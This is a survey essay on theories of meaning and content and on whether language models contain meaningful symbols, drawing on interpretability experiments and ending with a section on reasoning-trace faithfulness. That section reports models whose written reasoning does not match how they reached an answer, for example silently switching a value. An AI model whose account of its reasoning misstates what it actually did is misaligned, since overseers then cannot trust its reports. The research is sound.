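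Lewis himself prefers a limit that comes from the things referred to. The members of most collections of objects have nothing in common. His example is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few collections, such as all electrons, reflect real similarities, and others fall in between. Lewis calls the more natural ones more eligible, and he holds that the correct reading is the one that best combines eligible meanings with making what people say true.

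Eligibility does little to fix meaning in the three-object world, because being a dog is as natural a property as being a cat. It helps more as the vocabulary grows. If "cat" applied to dogs, then "purrs", "weighs four kilos" and "was born in March" would all have to be reinterpreted to match, and most of them would apply to collections of things with nothing in common. Lewis admits that some uncertainty would remain. For example, stages in a rabbit's life seem only a little less eligible than rabbits. The proposal is also hard to apply. Lewis counts the basic properties of physics as the most eligible and ranks the rest by the length of the chain of definitions connecting them to physics, but nobody has written out such a chain for cats.

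### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Lewis was concerned with words that people already use. Cognitive scientists who wanted to build a mind out of symbols had to ask how a system's symbols could come to mean anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how those meanings could belong to the system itself rather than depend on the people who read the symbols.

Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. Harnad thinks this task would be difficult but perhaps possible, because people have deciphered ancient languages with little more to go on. They could do so because they already spoke a language and knew the world that the texts described. In a second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad considers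 that impossible, and he thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind faces the same task.

The example resembles Searle's Chinese room, which Harnad presents as another case of the same problem. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument, unlike Searle's, is aimed only at symbolic systems. Harnad thinks combining them with neural networks can solve the problem.

Harnad's solution begins with the senses. When someone looks at a horse, it casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms an *iconic representation*, a kind of copy of that shape. By comparing copies, a person can tell that two animals look different without knowing what either is. To recognize a horse, the person also needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they might be confused with, such as donkeys. He suggests that a neural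 network could learn these features from many examples, with feedback about the right name for each, so that "horse" becomes the name of a category the system can pick out.

Other symbols can inherit this connection. If a system can recognize horses and stripes, the definition "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes" lets it recognize a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad expects such combinations to generate the rest of a language. He proposes two tests of whether an interpretation of the symbols belongs to the system itself. The symbols must combine systematically according to formal rules, and the system must be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He adds that passing both tests would not guarantee that the system subjectively experiences meaning.

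Harnad's proposal is more detailed than the robot reply to Searle, which only adds a camera and arms, and it rules out many readings that swap what the symbols refer to. For example, a system that calls horses "horse" when it sees them does not mean cherries by the word. But *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) argues that Harnad's problem covers only reference to physical things, and that none of the proposed solutions explains in general how a symbol can be about something. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it inherits an idea from the physical symbol system hypothesis, that of a ready-made symbol system that still has to be connected to the world.

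The learning process also depends on someone who already knows what "horse" means. The network learns to sort horses from donkeys because a teacher tells it when it is wrong, so the standard of correctness comes from outside the network. Without the teacher, the network has only a mechanism that responds to some animals and not others.

### A horse on a dark night

Mechanisms of this kind sometimes respond to the wrong thing. Suppose a woman who knows what cows are walks past a field on a dark night, sees a horse, and thinks "cow". Her thought is false. But horses on dark nights regularly cause her to think "cow", just as cows do. If a symbol means whatever regularly causes it, "cow" in her head means *cow or horse on a dark night*, and her thought is true. By the same reasoning, whatever she mistook for a cow would become part of what she meant, and she could never be wrong.

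Fodor named this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement) in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. The problem is a good test for any theory of content, because a symbol that cannot misrepresent something hardly represents it.

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explains content by information, which it defines with probabilities:

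A signal carries the information that something is a cow if the probability that it is a cow is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and lower without the signal.

Suppose that of every 100 times the woman thinks "cow", cows cause 95 and horses in the dark cause five. Given her thought, the probability that a cow is there is 0.95, so the thought does not carry that information. It does carry the information that a cow or a horse in the dark is there, because the probability of that is 1. Relaxing the definition to accept 0.95 would not help, because "a cow or a horse in the dark" is always at least as probable as "a cow".

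Dretske argued that a symbol acquires its content while a person is learning the concept. For example, a parent shows a child cows in daylight and corrects her mistakes, and the information that "cow" carries during those lessons becomes its content. If a horse later triggers the same symbol in her, her thought is false because the symbol still means cow.

Fodor objected that information depends on what would happen as well as on what does happen. If a horse had been standing in the dark during one of the lessons, the child would have thought "cow" too. So even during the lessons, her symbol carried only the information that there was either a cow or a horse in the dark. Dretske could reply that the parent would have corrected her. That is a reasonable description of teaching, but it means that correction, rather than information, fixes the symbol's meaning. Dretske later relied more on what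 a state has the function of indicating, as in his account of the blue jay.

### Mistakes that depend on successes

Fodor's own answer keeps the causes and asks how they depend on one another. He begins with what he calls robustness. As Lancaster University's *Fodor* explains it, a symbol can go on meaning cow even though things other than cows sometimes cause it. His proposal in *Psychosemantics* (1987), known as asymmetric dependence, comes to this for the woman in the field:

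The symbol "cow" means cow if cows cause it, other things cause it only because cows do, and cows would still cause it if those other things did not.

If the woman carried a flashlight, horses would no longer make her think "cow", but cows still would. If she had learned to use the symbol for chairs, cows would not make her think "cow", and neither would a horse that looks like a cow in the dark. The connection with horses therefore depends on the connection with cows, but not the other way round. By this condition, "cow" means cow, and her thought about the horse is false.

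The account gives the right result, but critics ask why the connections depend on one another in this way. The natural explanation is that the woman mistakes the horse for a cow, but this already relies on the content of her thought, which the account is supposed to explain. Fodor replies that he only has to state a condition that is sufficient for meaning and doesn't itself mention meaning, and that why the condition holds in a given case is a separate question. This answers the charge of circularity, but the account then explains little about how a symbol comes to meet the condition.

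A related difficulty is that cows and dark horses both affect the woman by looking a certain way, so both connections seem to depend on a connection between "cow" and cow-like looks. On Fodor's condition, the symbol might therefore mean *something that looks like a cow*, and she would be right to apply it to the horse. Fodor can answer that she has many ways of detecting cows, including their mooing, their hoofprints and a farmer's word, so breaking the symbol's connection with any one appearance would leave its connection with cows in place. This seems right about people, but it would not help with a simple animal that has only one way of detecting its prey.

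Philosophers disagree about how much this work achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher's blog post, recounts a conversation with three colleagues connected with Rutgers, where Fodor taught. They regarded it as accepted wisdom at Rutgers that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger had thought that Fodor, Dretske and others had made important progress.

### What a state is for

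A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it is failing to do so. Teleological accounts use this feature of functions to explain error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that theories of content have converged on two conditions: an inner state must carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Neither condition leaves room for mistakes by itself, so many theories add a function:

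A state represents cows if its function is to carry information about cows for the processes that use it. It has that function if natural selection or learning preserved it because it carried that information.

Suppose the woman learned to recognize cows as a child, when she had to fetch them for milking. When she thought "cow", she went out with a pail, and she got milk if the animal was in fact a cow. Her brain still connects the thought with that behavior because of those successes, and horses seen in the dark contributed nothing to them. When a horse triggers the thought now, the thought is not serving its function, and it is false.

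Versions of the account differ in where they locate the function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), asks what conditions allowed the processes that use a state to succeed in the past. Karen Neander asks what the processes that produce the state have the function of responding to. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea asks which correlations between inner states and the world explain how a system achieves the results that evolution or learning has reinforced.

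These differences matter in the case that critics raise most often. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small dark things that move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the objection that the mechanism in the frog's eye may have survived because it detects black spots, which in the frog's surroundings are usually flies. In the past, snapping at spots and snapping at flies provided the same food, so the history of selection does not seem to favor either description. If the frog's state means *black spot*, the frog is not mistaken when it swallows a pellet. The woman's state might similarly have the function of detecting cow-shaped outlines.

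On Millikan's version, the state means something like *food here*, because the frog's digestion benefited from food and not from blackness, so a pellet makes it false. Neander's version gives a different but still definite answer, since the frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things. The objection therefore shows that someone has to decide which functions fix content, as Millikan and Neander did differently, but not that functions leave content completely open. The question is less pressing for the woman, because she can learn to tell a cow from a painted outline of one, and that kind of learning gives her state a more specific function than anything in a frog's eye has.

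The appeal to history has the same drawback here as it did for Dretske's jay. An accidental copy of the woman would have no thoughts about cows, because she would lack the woman's history, so she could not mistake a horse for a cow.

### The part a symbol plays in thinking

All of these accounts rely on cows having some effect on the thinker, now or in the past. This makes them awkward for a phrase like "perpetual motion machine", since no such machine has ever caused anything. Ned Block's "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986) develops an alternative, conceptual role semantics:

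A symbol's meaning depends on its role in the thinker's mind: which perceptions lead to it, which inferences it takes part in, and which decisions it leads to.

The woman connects "cow" with thoughts about milk, mooing and calves. When she walks closer and hears the animal neigh, she withdraws her first thought and concludes that it was a horse. By her own reasoning, the first thought was a mistake. But her tendency to think "cow" when she sees certain shapes in the dark is also part of the symbol's role. To call the thought false, a defender of the account must first distinguish the parts of the role that contribute to meaning from those that are only habits of error.

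If every part contributes, a person who learns a new fact about cows changes the meaning of the word "cow", and with it the meaning of every thought connected with it. Two people could then rarely mean the same thing by a word. Defenders usually reply that meanings can be similar without being identical, or that only some inferences contribute to meaning.

The permutation argument is a more serious problem. Shuffling what the symbols refer to leaves every inference unchanged. If "Felix is a cat" and "every cat is an animal" lead to "Felix is an animal", they still do when "Felix" refers to the dog. A role that consists only of relations between symbols therefore cannot determine what any of them refers to, or whether a thought about a horse is false. Block can reply that his roles also include perception and action, which connect symbols with the world. He also allowed for a second component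 of meaning that concerns reference and truth. Both replies seem reasonable to me for a human thinker, but they leave the horse example for another account to explain, most likely one based on causes or functions. Millière and Buckner note that Block himself questioned whether a role is content or only determines it.

### Designation and error

For Newell and Simon, an expression designates whatever it lets a system affect or respond to. A milking robot might create the expression COW when its camera picks up certain shapes. If it creates COW in front of a horse on a dark night, follows the horse around the field and tries to attach the milking cups, it is both responding to the horse and affecting it. By the 1976 definition, COW designates the horse that night and a cow when the robot meets one the next morning, and the robot has made no mistake either time.

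The same thing happens inside a computer's memory, where designation works best. In the shopping-list example, cell 101 contained the number 200, the address of the fruit list. Suppose another routine moves the fruit list to cell 640 and puts a list of telephone numbers at cell 200, but leaves cell 101 unchanged. The program will follow the old address and print telephone numbers instead of fruit. Programmers call this a stale pointer and treat it as a bug. But the number 200 now designates the telephone list just as well as it once designated the fruit list, and it is wrong only because the programmer wanted cell 101 to lead to the fruit list.

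When the symbol CAT appears without a cat, Vera and Simon blame inaccuracy. That explanation requires a standard for when CAT should be present, which designation does not provide.

Newell and Simon would therefore have to distinguish what an expression gives a system access to from what it is supposed to give access to. A programmer's intentions can make that distinction for a stale pointer, but people and other animals, which the hypothesis also counts as physical symbol systems, have no programmer. It fits the hypothesis better to say that symbols get their functions from learning or natural selection, since Newell and Simon describe intelligent action as behavior that suits a system's ends. The symbol COW would then designate cows because the processes that use it help the system get milk when it corresponds to a cow.

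In many of the programs Newell and Simon discuss, a goal is just another expression in memory, such as the list of goals in the Tower of Hanoi program. What the goal is depends on what that expression designates, so the goal cannot fix designation in the first place. At least some of the system's ends have to come from the process that shaped it. Newell and Simon would also need a rule for determining whether a sentence is true from its parts. For instance, "that is a cow" is true if the object "that" designates is one of the things "cow" correctly applies to.

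These additions would make symbol systems harder to study, because inspecting a program would no longer be enough to tell what its symbols mean. Two robots could have the same program and memory contents, even if designers had adjusted one over many trials to find cows and the other to find horses. In the field that night, one would be wrong and the other right, and nobody could tell which by looking inside them.

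## Whether trained neural networks contain meaningful symbols

The milking robot's designers chose the expression COW and wrote the rules for handling it. Nobody does this for a neural network, and training produces only a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. It is unclear whether anything in that collection works as a symbol, and whether any of it has content. These questions are separate, since the pq-system's symbols have no content until somebody interprets them, and the sonar readings in Brooks's robots arguably had content without being symbols.

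### Dogs that chase cats

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that neural networks could not explain a basic fact about thinking, which they called systematicity. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate it with a person who understands "dogs chase cats" and can therefore also understand "cats chase dogs". This is easy to explain if thoughts are expressions made of symbols, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. But a network might have one unit for each thought, in which case it could have the first thought without the second.

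Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to behave like a symbol system. They argued that the network would then be only the hardware, and the symbolic theory would still explain the thinking.

Paul Smolensky tried to avoid both outcomes in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). In the networks he described, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit stands for something finer than a word. Exact laws hold only for the units. Symbolic rules describe the overall behavior approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates a more exact physics. In 1990 he published a way to store structured expressions in such patterns. A miniature version uses two numbers for each animal, and stores a sentence as the sum and the difference of its two animals:

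```
dog = (1, 3)     cat = (2, 1)

                     chaser + chased     chaser − chased
dogs chase cats          (3, 4)              (−1,  2)
cats chase dogs          (3, 4)              ( 1, −2)
```

Adding the two columns and halving the result gives the chaser, which in the first sentence is the dog, (1, 3). Subtracting the second column from the first and halving the result gives the cat. Either animal can fill either role, so the scheme is systematic, but neither column contains the pattern for "dog" on its own.

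Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a word in a written sentence is physically there and can have effects, whereas Smolensky's "dog" is only something one could calculate. This objection seems weak, because one layer of a network can add and halve, so the next layer can respond to "dog". Their other objection, that the design does not explain why thinkers are systematic, is harder to answer, because someone could just as easily build a network of the same kind that handles one sentence and not the other.

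For a long time, experimental results supported Fodor and Pylyshyn. Griffiths and colleagues report that even networks trained on perfectly systematic data often failed on new combinations, and that new architectures alone did not fix this. Larger models did better, as did networks trained on many small learning problems that each required generalizing to new combinations. About 67% of the sentences generated by the language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data. Changes that should not matter, such as capitalization and misspellings, still affect models' responses. But people are not perfectly systematic either, and both people and models judge an argument's logic partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

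Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behavior is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind, since networks now show similar behavior. They suggest that symbolic systems describe the problem a thinker has to solve, while networks may describe how people solve it. They also note that the networks learned from text, computer code and mathematics, which all come from symbol systems. Their conclusion weakens Newell and Simon's psychological evidence that intelligence requires symbols, but it does not refute the claim, because the networks may have developed symbols of their own.

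### The five requirements again

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has two places where symbols might be. One is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes what it has written so far. The other is its activations, the vectors it computes for each token in each of its layers. Newell and Simon's five requirements give different results for the two:

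```
requirement                     context window          activations
arbitrary designation           mostly                  in part
expressions for every process   in part                 not shown
free creation, modification     can add, not edit       no
stability                       yes, inside the window  yes
unbounded number                no                      no
```

Suppose a user writes "let K be the list bread, apples, pears". A good model can then count the items in K or print them, so K gives it access to the list, as any other letter could. The model learns to do this in training, and the architecture does not guarantee it. Words such as "sort" and "translate" designate processes the model can carry out, but no phrase makes it run one chosen layer by itself. The model can write any string, because every token has a nonzero probability. But it can only add to the end of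 the text, so to correct a line it has to write a new one and leave the old one in place.

Newell and Simon did not count limited memory against ordinary computers. This allowance is harder to justify for a context window, because adding memory to the computer does not ensure that the model can use texts longer than those it was trained on.

In the usual design, the model computes the vectors for a token once. It can use them when processing later tokens but cannot change them. The activations also cannot change the parameters, which hold whatever procedures the network has learned.

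Neither place meets all the requirements for a physical symbol system. Developers often give models tools to edit files and run the programs they write, and the combined system meets the requirements about as well as any computer. But the computer supplies most of what was missing, so this reveals little about how the network chooses its next token. That choice depends on the network's activations, where researchers have found something like a variable.

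### A variable for whatever came first

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave language models patterns to complete. Each problem had two complete examples and a third with its last item missing. Some problems followed the rule ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and others followed ABB, where it repeats the second. The items were random tokens, so the models could not rely on the tokens' usual associations. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

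The experiments concern attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current vector. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. To find the heads that track the rule, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts like these:

```
prompt 1 (ABA)              prompt 2 (ABB)
iac    ilege  iac           ilege  iac    iac
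ptest  yi     ptest         yi     ptest  ptest
ks     ixe    ?             ixe    ks     ?
```

The correct answer to both prompts is "ks". The complete examples in both prompts also end with the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest", but these repeat the first item in prompt 1 and the second item in prompt 2.

In a procedure called activation patching, the researchers run the model on prompt 2 and save a head's output at a chosen position. They then run the model on prompt 1, replace the same head's output with the saved one, and see how the answer changes. If the head only recorded which token was there, the replacement should make no difference at the end of an example, since the token is the same. If it recorded "same as the second item", the model should become more likely to answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

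They measured the lean with the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

```
effect = (score of ixe − score of ks, with the patch)
       − (score of ixe − score of ks, without it)
```

Yang and colleagues averaged this over prompts that the model had answered correctly. The effects fell into three stages:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, mark the last item of each complete example as an A or a B, whatever the token is.
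- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the token that currently fills that role, such as "ks". A different patch revealed these, one that kept the rule and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example.

Other tests supported this account. At the third item, the abstraction heads gave most weight to the first item in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the two rules using the heads' outputs on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. When Yang and colleagues disabled heads in order of their effect, most effective first, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same result.

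They found the three stages in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of various sizes. The older GPT-2 models did badly on the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads.

Later experiments changed models' answers, which a shift in scores need not do. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the same three stages in three model families. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one.

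The variable A is much like the number 200 in cell 101 of the shopping list. It designates in Newell and Simon's sense, because it gives later heads access to a token stored elsewhere and can stand for "ks" in one prompt and "ptest" in another. The designation is less clean than in a computer, since the outputs of the abstraction heads also retain some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out a symbolic procedure or only approximates one. The same three stages appeared in verbal analogies, but heads that mattered for one task or relation often did not matter for another. The evidence supports symbols with a few fixed roles in short patterns, which is much less than a general system of expressions.

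### Where the variables come from

Yang and colleagues suggest that networks can acquire abstract reasoning only by developing some form of symbol processing. One of them, Taylor Webb, also co-wrote the paper by Griffiths and colleagues, which is more doubtful about symbols, and a later study that complicates the claim that symbol processing is necessary. In that later study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They estimated the average difference between the activations for the two rules, added it at the decisive token of a new prompt, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

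With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the networks reached 95% accuracy on new prompts, but the intervention switched only 5% of their answers, so they apparently solved the problem another way. The intervention switched 95% of answers with ten rules, and close to 100% with two rules and 500 or more tokens. Training the small-vocabulary networks for much longer also sharply increased the share of answers it switched.

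So a network can answer correctly before it has anything like a variable, and the advantage of a variable shows up when the data change. In another experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on data in which some tokens appeared only as A or only as B, then reversed those roles in the test. Networks with a small vocabulary whose tokens all had fixed roles in training failed this test, while those with a large vocabulary passed.

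A plain network without attention heads also reached 100% on the intervention, although it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task. But these small networks differed from Llama in that they developed only the first of the three kinds of head and applied the rule through a kind of rotation of their vectors.

These variables designate only other tokens. "Ks" is not about anything, so even if a model handles it perfectly, that is no evidence about whether the model's states can be about cows.

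### What a probe can find

Millière and Buckner's two conditions for content were that a state carries information about something and that the system uses this information. The standard test for the first condition is probing. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some fact about each input from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain enough information to work out the fact.

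A probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself. Suppose some activations record the digits of two numbers. A powerful enough probe could learn to multiply them and report the product accurately, even though the network had never multiplied anything. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels can learn a lot by itself, so its success on real ones is weak evidence about the network. Even if the information is in the activations, later parts of the network may not use it, and no check of this kind can rule that out.

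Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a more specific control in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a small language model on programs for Karel, a simulated robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids and the five final grids that a program produced from them, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

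Jin and Rinard then probed the activations while the model was writing. The probes had to report the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it, after each command. The activations might have contained only a list of the commands so far, with the probe working out the robot's movements for itself. In that case, a probe should learn any other meaning of the commands just as well. So they changed the meanings, recalculated where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes on the old activations. One change swapped left and right. The other reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. The numbers are average accuracies in percent:

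```
                        original    left and right    all five
                        meanings       swapped       reassigned
linear probe              63.2           57.3           53.1
one-layer network         79.1           76.7           66.7
two-layer network         82.3           80.6           76.1
```

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so the activations fit what the commands really do better than they fit the altered meanings. But the margin is modest. Swapping left and right makes the task nearly a mirror image of the original, so it should be about equally hard, and the largest probe scored only 1.7 points lower on it. The prompt also contains the correct final grids, which are more useful for predicting the robot's real path than an imaginary one. Activations that simply recorded the whole prompt could therefore account for some of the difference.

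The study did not test whether the model used the information, but work on the board game Othello did. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, found a representation of the board in its activations, and edited it. According to Jin and Rinard, the model's next moves then fitted the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed later in 2023 that a linear probe can read the board if its labels are "mine" and "theirs". Li's team had needed more complicated probes because they had used the labels "black" and "white".

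A model can also make good predictions from a poor representation of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions included streets that do not exist, and models trained on direct routes often failed when forced to take detours. A model that does well in Karel's world or in Othello therefore may not have an equally good representation of everything it writes about.

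### Words a model is ready to say

A probe looks for whatever its designer has labeled. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from what a state would make the model write. Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final vectors, both at the current token and at later ones. They average these effects over many positions in a thousand texts. The result is one matrix J for each layer, which they apply to an activation vector h:

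```
lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J h ) )
```

Here W is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that h would make the model more likely to write, averaged over many contexts. Averaging picks out words the model is generally ready to use, whether or not it writes them next.

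In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens produced "halfway" and "done" as the count advanced, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens produced words for a bug when the model had seen only the code, and for a protein's function when it had seen only the protein's sequence.

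The words also correspond to something the model uses. When researchers suppressed this part of its activity, it could still write fluently and take in text, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved in the same situations when no one interrupted it, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

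This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy. But the lens finds only concepts that a single token in the vocabulary can express, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete. The lens also describes each state with a word. If the word "halfway" means something when the model writes it, the state that prepares the model to write it plausibly means something related, but whether the word means anything there is disputed.

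### The octopus and the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It manages small talk, but when the islander writes that an angry bear is coming and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't offer anything useful because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

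Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. The argument is close to Harnad's dictionary and to the causal accounts of content, but adds the speaker's intentions. In their thought experiment, an octopus that learns English only by eavesdropping cannot advise someone facing a bear. As a prediction about behavior, this has not held up, because models now give sensible advice about bears, which their training text often mentions. The claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction, since an octopus that had overheard a thousand conversations about bears might give good advice and still, on this view, not mean bears by "bear".

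Bender and Koller also considered programs. Jin and Rinard note that Bender and Koller allowed for learning meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if a human developer had given the learner the ability to interpret the tests. The Karel model had no such built-in ability, so insofar as its activations represent the robot, it is a counterexample to that condition. It does not settle whether a model could learn what "bear" means from text, because the Karel model's training text described Karel's whole world square by square.

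In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a version of conceptual role semantics. They argue that meaning doesn't require reference, since many meaningful words have no object to point to. Suppose somebody describes the animal in the dark field to a chatbot, which answers that it is probably a cow. If the chatbot connects "cow" with milk and calves, and changes its answer on hearing that the animal neighed, then on their view it has at least part of the concept. They add that researchers can't settle the matter from a model's architecture or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. On this view, studies like those of Yang and Gurnee provide the right kind of evidence.

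The permutation argument implies that those connections do not settle what "cow" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they defend meaning without reference, but then they have not explained why the chatbot's answer is false when the animal is a horse.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen explain this by the way speakers get words from one another. They draw on Putnam and on Saul Kripke, who held that people can use a name to refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms, which Richard Dedekind found first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that leads back to him. A language model gets its words from people too. If this puts it in the same chain as people who say "cow", the word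 in its answer refers to cows, and the answer about the horse is false.

On this account, the causal links between words and things run through a community of speakers, so a model does not need to perceive what its words refer to. This answers the octopus argument fairly directly, since most people who use the word "Peano" have had no more contact with him than the octopus has had with bears. But a model may not be able to join the causal chain, because Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the name as the person she got it from did, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's lack of contact with the world is not a good reason to deny that its words refer.

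Borrowed reference applies to the words a model writes, and may not extend to the states inside it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address those states with a teleological account, in which a network's training plays the role of natural selection. They argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. An image is only more input unless the system's states have the function of tracking what the image shows.

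On their account, the chatbot's content depends on what its training rewarded. Predicting the next token rewards a match with what people write, including their mistakes. If most people wrote that whales are fish, training would reward a state that helped to predict "fish" after "whales are", so the state's function might be to track what people write about whales rather than whales themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training on human judgments can supply the missing connection, because people reward answers partly for being true. That is a better reason to say that a state has the function of tracking whales or cows, but only to the extent that the people giving the rewards can tell which answers are true.

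## What it takes for a reasoning trace to track meaning

A reasoning trace is made of ordinary words and numbers, so anyone who knows English and arithmetic can read it as a series of claims about the problem, whether or not the model that wrote it means anything. People also tend to read it as an account of how the model got its answer. Its success in either role depends on several properties that researchers often conflate.

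A very easy problem is enough to distinguish symbol manipulation from tracking meaning. A teacher has 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils remain? A model writes "4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19" and answers 19.

### Five properties and their tests

Let q be the problem, including anything else in the prompt, t the trace and a the answer.

- **Truth of the steps.** Every step in t, in its ordinary reading, is true of the situation that q is about.
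- **Trace validity.** Every step in t follows from q and the earlier steps.
- **Causal dependence.** With q held fixed, changing the content of t changes a.
- **Faithfulness.** t reports the factors that in fact led the model to a.
- **Legibility.** The ordinary reading of t matches the information that the model draws from t.

| Property | Test | What a pass leaves open | What a failure leaves open |
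|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the steps | Compare each step with the facts | Whether the steps support the answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Trace validity | Check each step against the problem and the earlier steps | Whether the problem is accurate, and whether the model used the trace | Whether the answer is right, and whether the trace helped |
| Causal dependence | Edit, remove or replace the trace | Whether the ordinary meaning of the text mattered | Whether the model ignored the trace or repaired it |
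| Faithfulness | Change a suspected influence and see whether the trace mentions it | Whether other influences went unmentioned | Whether the trace contributed too |
| Legibility | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | Whether the model used the trace at all | Whether the rewording lost some ordinary meaning |

The term "faithfulness" causes the most confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, report that it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity as used here. Other researchers use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. *FACT-E* (2026) counts an erroneous step as a failure of faithfulness, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful process to be both correct and causally connected to the answer. By either paper's standard,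 a model that miscalculates, writes the mistake down and acts on it is unfaithful, even though its trace accurately records what went wrong.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four parts, including sound reasoning. They call the four jointly necessary but also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. The choice of definition affects findings. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on the same data.

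### True steps and valid steps

Suppose a model writes "4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 5 = 19". Both equations are false, but the second error cancels the first, so the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses 13, the correct length, when adding the sides, without mentioning the change. Such traces can be common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a set of olympiad-level questions on which the share of correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8%.

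A trace can also be invalid even though every equation in it is true. In "4 × 6 = 24, 6 − 1 = 5, 24 − 5 = 19", the arithmetic is correct, but the trace gets the 5 from the size of a box, which has nothing to do with how many pencils the teacher gave away. If she had given away 7, the same method would still produce 19. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss this error. Catching it requires checking each step against the quantities it should use, as the program in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) does for computer-generated school problems.

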